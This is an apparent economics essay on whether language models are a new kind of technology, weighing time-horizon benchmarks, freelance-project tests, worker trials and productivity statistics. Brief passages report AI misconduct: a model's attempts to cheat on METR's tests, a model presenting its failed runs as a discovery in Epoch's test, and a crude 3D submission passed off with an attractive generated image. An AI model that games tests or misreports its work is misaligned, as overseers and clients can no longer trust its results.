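No earlier program could summarise a meeting, draft a letter and also write code, so the breadth of language models looks like a difference in kind. Its economic importance is less certain, because firms could already buy separate programs for many of those tasks. We can judge its importance by whether firms replace their specialised models with language models. If an insurer keeps its fraud model and has a language-model agent run it, the insurer has found that breadth does not replace tested accuracy.

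### Ordinary language in place of custom integration

Programs normally exchange data in fixed formats, and a programmer has to write a connector wherever two formats differ. An insurer with ten programs needs 45 connectors if every pair requires its own. A language-model agent that can use each program's existing screens and commands needs ten, one for each program. A shared data format would also reduce the number to ten, but all the suppliers would have to agree on it first.

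Hasan and colleagues treat plain-language instructions as the latest in a long series of ways to program computers, different from earlier ones in degree rather than in kind. The first programmers wrote binary instructions for a particular machine. Assembly language replaced the numbers with short words, and later languages hid almost all the details of the machine.

However, English doesn't give each instruction a defined meaning, as a conventional programming language does. "Pay any claim that looks fine" could mean a dozen different rules, so somebody must still settle what the insurer intends and then test whether the agent does it. The useful measurement is therefore the total staff time needed to handle claims on a new type of policy, including testing and supervision. If supervision grows by as many hours as programming shrinks, the firm saves no staff time.

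### Software that writes software

A language model can also write the rule-based programs that firms used to pay programmers to write. Suppose a clerk spends ten hours a month copying figures between two systems, at $30 an hour, or $3,600 a year. A program that costs $40,000 to write would take 11 years to pay for itself, so the firm keeps the clerk. If a model and a few hours of checking bring the cost down to $2,000, the program pays for itself in under seven months.

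Language models make programming cheaper, as compilers and spreadsheets did, and the programs they write are ordinary software that runs without the model. The difference is one of degree, but it may be large, because offices have many tasks that were too small to justify a programmer. If it is large, firms would automate work that takes only a few hours a month. The programs would also have to keep working for a few years, because a firm gains nothing if repairs use up the money it saved on writing them.

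### Skills that can be copied

Firms could always copy a payroll program at almost no cost, but with a language model the copy can include a skill that previously existed only in trained people. An insurer that needs 500 claims handlers, each with six months of training, must pay for 250 years of training. Once one AI agent can do the work, the insurer can run 500 copies of it as soon as it has the computing power. The payments company Klarna said that its customer-service bot handled 2.3 million chats in one month in early 2024, which the company equated to the work of 700 people.

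Two things limit the advantage. Each instance uses computing power for as long as it works, so running a second agent costs far more than running a second copy of a payroll program. The copies also share their faults. Unlike 500 people, who will misread an invoice in different ways, 500 instances of one model may misread it in the same way and wrongly refuse thousands of claims before anyone sees a pattern.

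Hurricanes can test whether language models let employers expand skilled work quickly. After a hurricane, an insurer may receive ten times its usual number of claims in a week and have to bring in adjusters from elsewhere. If insurers that use AI agents handle such weeks without an increase in cost or errors per claim, they can expand skilled work in a way no earlier employer could.

### The case for continuity

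Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think that most of this debate starts from the wrong comparison. They see a large model as a new way to use what other people have recorded, which makes it similar to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot's conversational manner hides these people. Humans have always told stories about invented characters, and they talk about markets and states as if these had minds.

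The comparison with markets depends on coarse-graining, the physicists' term for describing a complicated system by a few of its features and dropping the rest. A price is one example. When wheat becomes more expensive, bakers know to use less of it without needing to know whether the cause was a drought or a war, and nobody can work out the cause from the price alone. Similarly, a claim form that records our homeowner's leak as "water damage" leaves out the corroded joint.

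Discarding information makes large systems manageable, but it can hide what matters. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which watched a few key variables before 2008 and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building. A language model is likewise a compressed version of its training text. Developers train it to be right on average, so it should be most accurate on common cases and least accurate on rare or new ones.

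An average can hide this weakness almost completely. Suppose that 995 of every 1,000 claims involve familiar kinds of damage and five involve a new plastic pipe that fails in an unfamiliar way. A model that gets every familiar claim right and every new one wrong is 99.5 percent accurate. Reporting accuracy separately for unusual cases reveals the problem.

Askitas makes the bolder claim that a language model cannot predict an idea no one has expressed. He sees the same limit in forecasts from past values, which work well until something unprecedented happens. No model of Volkswagen's share price could have predicted its fall of nearly 30 percent in 2015, because the company had hidden its cheating on emissions tests. A language model can produce sentences that nobody has written before, but in his view they stay close to the pattern of its training text.

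Farrell and colleagues say that comparing language models with earlier technologies such as print makes their possible impact look larger, since print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes his co-author Cosma Shalizi, who wrote in a 2010 essay that the "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, has already happened and was the industrial revolution. Farrell sees AI as a further stage of that long upheaval. A reader can therefore accept that language models are similar in kind to earlier technologies and still expect them to have a larger effect than computers had. The comparison conflicts more directly with forecasts in which models act on goals of their own, because Farrell and colleagues think that current models lack the abilities this would take, though they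 accept that some future AI system could have them.

### Data as a limit on automation

If language models compress what people have recorded, they should struggle with work that leaves no record. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds an economic model around this limit. In it, a machine's productivity at a task depends on data about that task, and doing the work produces that data as a by-product. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper. For example, each recorded claim makes machines slightly better at processing claims, whether a person or a machine handled it, so workers gradually train the machines that replace them.

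How far this goes depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on η, which measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. If productivity is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η, then among tasks that machines already do, output and the new data that comes with it are proportional to existing data raised to the power η × σ. If η is 0.5 and σ is 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use, a task with 100 times as much data as another produces only about twice as much new data (100^0.15 ≈ 2). The smaller stock of data therefore grows about 50 times faster in percentage terms and catches up.

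If σ were 3, the task with more data would produce 1,000 times as much new data as the other, so its lead would grow. Machines end up doing nearly everything when σ is below 1/η, but when σ is above that threshold, automation can stop partway, with capital concentrated in a few tasks that have plenty of data.

Even when automation is eventually complete, the last part is slow. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law over time. If the share were inversely proportional to the number of years, for example, 10 percent after ten years would fall to 5 percent after twenty and 1 percent after a hundred. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

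Data from one task can also help with another, which matters a great deal for language models. For example, a language model might improve at insurance letters after training on legal ones. In the economic model, if a chain of such spillovers connects all tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever the values of σ and η. These results are theoretical and don't predict how long full automation would take.

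Unlike Polanyi's paradox, the limit on data can ease as an office handles more claims, because each claim that someone writes down adds to the record, even if nobody can state the rules for deciding it. Farboodi and colleagues report that companies are collecting more data on how employees work, and that developers are building imitation offices, with an email inbox and a chat account, to train models in. An insurer could measure how much such data helps by recording how one department handles its calls and decisions, training an agent on the recordings, and comparing it with an agent trained without them.

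### What the mathematics of 2026 shows about novelty

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They devised the argument and specified the checks, which a computer then carried out on well over a thousand cases. In 2026 language models began to find mathematical arguments themselves.

In May an AI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he had not necessarily expected to see one of them solved in his lifetime. A result followed in September on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Guillen (2026) describes it in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* as a proof that a solution can break down in finite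 time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Häggström (2026) in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, each solving a well-known open problem.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is, in effect, that the number of primes up to any point stays close to a known estimate. They released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks finished without errors the next day. By 25 November a team at Anthropic, also working with Claude, had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines.

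This result contradicts the strong form of Askitas's prediction. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no training text contained one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, argues that people had named this problem for decades beforehand as the warning sign to watch for, so AI companies were not just picking famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. He adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

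Defenders of continuity can reply that the models recombined existing ideas, and the evidence partly supports them. The Lean proof uses many published results, and Alpöge guided the search from a simpler problem in which two ideas seemed to fit together, though he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. An earlier result on the zeta function, the subject of Riemann's hypothesis, extended other mathematicians' work, and Anthropic says it was a by-product of a failed attempt on the hypothesis. But human mathematicians also build on published results. Unless the defenders say in advance which discovery would *not* count as recombination, they could give the same reply to any result.

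In August 2026, Gowers wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced a flood of results. The 722 manuscripts appeared two months later. They are much closer to a flood, but they concern problems that people had already posed, and mathematicians also decide which questions and definitions are worth having.

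A better argument for caution is that mathematics has an unusually good checker. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being right. After 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 99.3 percent, and the proof-checking program Lean can identify it. Developers can also use a checker during training, by rewarding a model for solutions that pass, so that it learns from solutions no person wrote down. Where such a checker exists, it is less accurate to describe models as compressed human text. Yudkowsky expects the methods to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, which he thinks includes improving AI. But an insurer has no program that can identify the correct answer to an unprecedented claim among 5,000 attempts.

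Some mathematicians object to the results on different grounds. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must give people insight, and that Claude's does not. Their objection is about what counts as a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis is true either way. Cohn (2026) raises a practical worry in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, where he argues that people who lack understanding cannot work out which answers they need. If he is right, understanding becomes the limiting factor as proofs become easier to produce. Yates (2026) similarly suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing mathematics may stop being the bottleneck.

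Language models differ in kind from earlier research software in mathematics, but whether they do in fields without a quick check is still unsettled. For work outside research, the claims office could run a modest test. It would give an agent and experienced staff the same claims about a product that went on sale after the agent's training ended. Suppose the agent's error rate rises from 2 percent on ordinary claims to 12 percent on the new ones, while the staff's rises from 3 percent to 9. Some increase is expected for both, but the agent's is ten percentage points and the staff's is six. If a gap like that lasted from one generation of models to the next, it would support Farrell and colleagues. If it closed, their main reason for expecting models to fail on new cases would be gone.

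## What work the models finish and what the statistics show

An insurer that tests an agent on claims learns how often the agent gets a claim right. Before that accuracy can show up as economic growth, the agent has to finish work that someone would pay for, firms have to use it, and the hours they save have to appear in national statistics. Suppose agents cut the time for certain tasks by 30 percent, these tasks fill a fifth of all working hours, and firms use agents for a tenth of those hours. The country then saves 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.6 percent, of its working hours. A forecaster who applies the 30 percent to the whole economy overstates the saving fiftyfold.

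### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of finished work, the time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model has a 50 percent time horizon of two hours if it should succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records their times. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve, which we can write as

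*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and on 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

The best model's horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a full working year, in autumn 2028.

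The 27 hours are the time a person would need for the task. Agents usually finish several times faster. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer in the first week, and an employee who knows the code would need less time. METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. They also did worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

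The horizon estimates are rough. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). One reason is that METR had few long tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counts about 230 tasks, none over 30 hours, and estimates that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. METR (2026) also found that one model's result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat by exploiting the test.

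The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in those times could still change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate depends more on the choice of tasks than on the human completion times. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

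Equal doublings in time horizon may also represent unequal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones, but much more to get from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes early progress look faster in METR's trend than it was. It matters less for the newest models, which passed that range long ago.

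The larger doubt is whether time horizons on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own research work. The extrapolation implied that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out to about 12 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a different index, which may account for some of the gap. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which also suggests a shorter horizon than METR's.

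Models show a similar weakness on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore give the kind of task, the success rate and the number of hours.

### Paid projects and the cost of checking

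The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary business. It contains 240 projects that freelancers did for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare an AI agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether the agent's are at least as good. Scale Labs reports 94.4 percent agreement for this method.

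In October 2025 the best agent passed on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 99 projects, or 41.3 percent, for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models account for only part of the rise, because for the July results the Center also gave agents a desktop with over 30 professional programs and added a second agent to criticise the work before submission.

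To benefit from an agent with these scores, a firm must also pay for checking its work. Suppose the firm always tries the agent first, and an employee checks each result and redoes every failed project from scratch. The expected human time per project is then the checking time plus the failure rate multiplied by 11.5 hours.

| Agent's success rate | Human hours per project, one-hour check | Human hours per project, three-hour check |
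|---|---|---|
| No agent | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 2.5% | 12.2 | 14.2 |
| 15.8% | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| 41.3% | 7.8 | 9.8 |

If checking the agent's work takes one hour, the agent saves time once it succeeds on more than 8.7 percent of projects; if checking takes three hours, it has to succeed on 26 percent. The sixfold rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent was therefore worth little to a firm that discards failed work, while the next rise saved about three hours a project. A firm that can repair failed work would benefit earlier. This is one reason test scores can climb for a year before anyone notices an economic effect, and why the effect can then grow quickly.

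A firm deciding whether to switch to an agent needs to know its running cost as well as its success rate. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project. If every project had used the full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, nearly five times the median price. Most projects stayed under the limit, so the true cost was lower.

Firms cannot yet hand the checking to another AI system either. An automated judge the Center tried accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model alongside an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the model is crude, and current agents are weak at operating 3D software.

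The index also shows that time horizons transfer poorly between kinds of work. Models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. A 27-hour horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do a three-hour job for a musician.

Even a model that scored near 100 percent would leave part of the work undone. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. In most jobs, someone first has to find out what the client wants and which files matter.

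Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, which includes more of this context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models met 65 percent of Epoch's requirements for its staff, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every result. One model ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the systems it was testing. A later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that no model met the staff standard.

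However, Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops tasks once models master them, models will keep failing it even while automation advances. Judging progress from such a test therefore requires knowing which tasks were removed as well as which remain.

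### How bad the failures are

Most of these measures count passes and failures, which hides how much the results vary and how serious the errors are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* and add that models may have seen test answers during training. To avoid these problems, they used a 2016 competition in which statisticians wrote a single program to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing the data. The organisers had built the datasets with known correct answers and kept the entries private.

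Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same instructions twenty times. Three of its programs did not run, and five more produced extreme errors. The worst missed by an average of 219 billion standard deviations, when 0.8 counts as a large effect. Eight did about as well as the mid-ranked original entries, but none matched the best human entries. The human experts did better on average and varied less.

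One of the five programs was off by 219 billion standard deviations, and anyone who looked at that result would discard it. Another was off by about three, which a hurried manager might accept. A firm therefore needs to know how many errors would get past its checks, which an average score does not measure.

The experiment compares one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, with specialists who chose to enter a competition. That is a higher standard than most office work requires. Perrett and colleagues also assert that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. Their advice to repeat the same task and record the size of the errors still applies to newer models.

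### Trials with people at work

Many firms keep their employees and give them language models, so it also matters how much faster people work with a model. Randomised trials measure this best because they assign the model at random, so the workers who get it and those who don't should otherwise be alike.

For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and had them work with one of 13 language models or without one. Their tasks, such as evaluating a supplier's contract, took 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7. With a model, earnings per minute before bonuses rose by 81 percent and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Including bonuses, people earned $1.79 a minute instead of $0.73.

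Each year of progress in the models brought a modest saving in time, about 8 percent per task, or two minutes on a 25-minute task. Models trained with more computing power also did better work on their own, but the work people did with them was no better. Merali concludes that people settle for a fixed standard. The pay scheme may have encouraged this, since a grade of 7 earned no more than a grade of 5.

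The gains depended on the type of task. On analysis and writing, using a model added $1.58 a minute to earnings. On tasks that required other software, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it, using a model added $0.34, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants had only a chat window with few tools, so agents can probably do more on such tasks now than the trial showed.

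METR's 2025 developer trial had a much less favourable result. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to save 24 percent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The sample was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The most useful result is the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured, because many claims about AI's benefits come from surveys that ask people how much time they save.

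METR's larger follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to save programmers time. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, although both results were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true savings were larger, because the trial missed cases in which AI probably helped most. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it.

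METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This was a pilot on one task, and it measured the improvement between two models, not the total benefit of AI. Still, a 45 percent reduction in time is far more than Merali's 8 percent a year, so rates measured on short chat tasks may be a poor guide to longer work with agents.

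These trials measure how long workers take on selected tasks. A worker who saves an hour may spend it on more work, on checking or on a longer break, and a programmer who finishes sooner may just wait longer for a colleague's approval. Finding the effect on a firm's output requires counting what the whole firm delivers.

### How use spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products. Early adopters then learn what the products are good for. Finally, organisations rearrange their work around the technology, and laws and professional standards may have to change. New models can appear every few months while this last stage takes decades, as it did with electric motors.

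Narayanan and Kapoor expect concerns about reliability and safety to slow the later stages most where errors have serious consequences. They cite a model that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. It had performed much better in Epic's own tests.

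Even a safe system takes time to prove safe. Suppose an insurer will let an agent pay claims on its own only if it makes serious mistakes in fewer than one claim in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident of this, the insurer needs to see the agent handle about 30,000 claims in a row without a serious mistake, which takes 300 days at 100 claims a day. If the supplier replaces the model after four months, the insurer may have to start again, so rapid progress can delay adoption.

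The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The essay argues that people adopt language models without waiting for institutions, and that doctors and lawyers already consult chatbots in work that is supposed to be heavily regulated. The scenario in *AI 2027* also does not require the whole economy to reorganise, because the decisive use of AI happens inside AI companies, which can adopt their own models at once.

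In a joint article in November 2025, the two sides agreed that models would probably soon reach top scores on most existing tests but might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They still disagree about how much slow adoption matters if AI speeds up its own development. Economic growth outside the AI industry, however, is hard to achieve without Narayanan and Kapoor's later stages. A hospital's output, for example, cannot rise until the hospital changes what it does.

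Adoption figures can support either side, depending on whether one counts users or hours. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a number few products have ever reached so quickly. In a US survey that the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ran in August 2025, about 55 percent of working-age adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 5.7 percent of their hours. The workers' estimates of the time it saved them came to 1.6 percent of all working hours. Workers may have overestimated the savings, as METR's programmers did, and usage has probably grown since the survey.

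The share of firms that report using AI depends on how the question is worded. In autumn 2025 about 10 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. When the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, the share rose to about 17 percent. Most of that increase came from the new question, so a forecaster who joined the two figures would overstate the growth in AI use. The number of users or firms is also a poor measure of output, because someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week counts as much as a programmer who uses an agent all day.

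### What the productivity figures show

If AI saves working time on a large scale, output per hour should rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, puts growth in US output per hour outside farming at 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent. Both are annual rates, which assume four quarters of the same growth. In the quarter itself, output per hour rose about 1.2 percent.

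Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the whole year, so growth in the other three quarters averaged only about 1.6 percent at an annual rate. The revision changed the yearly figure much less than the quarterly one. The first estimate for the year, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was only slightly lower. People who treat one quarter as a trend usually quote that quarter's growth at an annual rate and leave out the change over the year.

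Productivity figures can support either an enthusiastic or a sceptical view, depending on the period, comparison and sector chosen. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is clearly faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but barely above the 2.2 percent average since 1947. The period since 2019 also includes three years before ChatGPT was released. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

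Annual productivity growth often differs from its trend by a percentage point or more, so an increase from 2 to 3 percent could take several years to distinguish from chance. Growth of 10 percent would be obvious almost immediately, but nothing like that has appeared in the data so far. The data are compatible with either a modest effect of AI or no effect.

### Why it is hard to credit AI

Building a data centre adds to US output before anyone uses it. If a company spends $1 billion on a data centre and $600 million of that goes on imported chips, the remaining $400 million counts as US output, even if the building stands idle. Total factor productivity is a better measure because it leaves out growth that comes only from using more equipment. A forecaster should also separate industries that build AI from those that use it, since the forecasts of rapid growth depend on gains in the industries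 that use it.

In the third quarter, output rose while hours worked stayed the same. This could mean that AI did more of the work, but the business cycle can produce the same pattern, because firms tend to meet new demand with their existing staff before they hire. Average output per hour can also rise because the mix of workers changes. If ten engineers each produce $100 an hour and five waiters each produce $30, the average is about $77. If the waiters lose their jobs, the average rises to $100, although no one has become more productive. Something like this happened in 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and measured productivity rose sharply.

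At first, reorganisation distorts the figures in the opposite direction. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 employees off their usual work for a year to redesign how it handles claims. Its measured output falls by about 5 percent, because statisticians do not count the new procedures as output. When the procedures later raise output, the statistics show no investment behind the increase, so productivity growth looks better than it is.

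Optimists can reasonably use this to explain weak figures, but they could explain away any figure the same way unless they can show that firms are spending heavily on training and redesign.

The labour share, the part of output that goes to workers as pay, was 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the past year, hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. Automation would have this effect, because when machines take over tasks, income moves from workers to the machines' owners. But the labour share has been falling since about 2000, and economists also blame the growing market power of large firms and import competition. To attribute the latest fall to language models, one would have to show that the labour share fell more in the industries that use them most.

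### Young workers and wages

Studies of particular groups can detect effects that national totals hide. In the best-known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to study occupations whose tasks language models can do, such as programming and customer service. After late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Pay changed little. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace work rather than to assist with it.

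The three economists compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies cannot explain the result. Firms could still have hired too many junior programmers during the pandemic and then cut back on juniors in particular. The timing partly supports this explanation, because the decline began around the release of ChatGPT, before firms had much chance to reorganise. In a separate study of US firms, Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found that companies that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment relative to other companies, mainly by hiring fewer people. That strengthens the case that AI had an effect, though companies that adopt it may differ in other ways.

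Other researchers found almost no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Their 2025 study found average effects on both close to zero, with estimates precise enough to rule out all but very small changes. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, but little of that saving led to higher pay. In the United States, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than when the internet spread, and that the change had started before ChatGPT was released.

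These results can all be true. If young people in the most exposed occupations make up 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their employment removes about a quarter of a percent of all jobs, which would be too small to notice in the national figures. Denmark may also differ from the United States in how easily firms cut staff. All of these studies cover a time when even the best agents finished very few freelance projects, so they cannot show how the models of late 2026 affect employment. For that, a forecaster needs the same payroll data for 2026 and 2027.

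Company announcements arrive sooner than the statistics, but they may overstate or understate how many jobs were cut because of AI. In 2025 US employers named AI as the reason for about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded. Some employers may blame AI to avoid telling investors that sales are weak, while others may leave AI out to avoid bad publicity.

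In 2024 Klarna said its chatbot did the work of 700 people. In 2025 it began recruiting human customer-service staff again, and its chief executive conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality. A claim like Klarna's is easier to judge a year later, when a reader can check whether the company still serves as many customers with fewer people and whether competitors that did not adopt AI cut just as many jobs.

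## From cheaper tasks to economic growth

It is not yet possible to tell from the 2026 productivity statistics whether AI has had a modest effect or none, so forecasters have to base their estimates on assumptions about tasks. A short multiplication is enough if AI makes tasks somewhat cheaper, but it fails if AI makes them almost free. Growth then depends on the tasks that AI has not made cheaper, because they limit total output.

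### Share times saving

The multiplication comes from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy that uses its resources efficiently, a small saving on one task raises total factor productivity by roughly the task's share of the economy times the percentage saved. Suppose a country spends 5 percent of GDP on handling insurance claims, and that cost falls by 10 percent. Productivity then rises by 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. Firms will move some staff and machines in response, but if these were already in their best use, moving a few of them adds almost nothing to the gain.

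Acemoglu applied this theorem to AI in 2024. He put tasks exposed to AI at 19.9 percent of GDP and expected firms to find AI profitable for 23 percent of them within ten years, so the affected tasks would make up 4.6 percent of GDP. He expected AI to cut the labour cost of those tasks by 27 percent. Labour is about 53 percent of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. His April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent because it used a labour share of 57 percent.

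Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept the formula, changed the inputs and got a result ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Their plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | 57% | 57% |
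| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

Three differences together produce the tenfold gap. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's because it comes from a study that rated the abilities a job requires rather than the tasks it involves. Their profitability figure is about twice as high because they assume that computing gets 22 percent cheaper each year, while Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at current costs. Their saving is one and a half times Acemoglu's because they include a trial in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu left out because its task was too narrow.

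A rise in output per hour reduces cost by a smaller percentage, and treating the two as equal is a common mistake at this step. Customer-service staff in one of the trials eventually handled about 25 percent more chats per hour with AI, which reduces the time per chat by about 20 percent. The error grows with the gain, since a worker who becomes twice as productive saves 50 percent of the time, not 100 percent.

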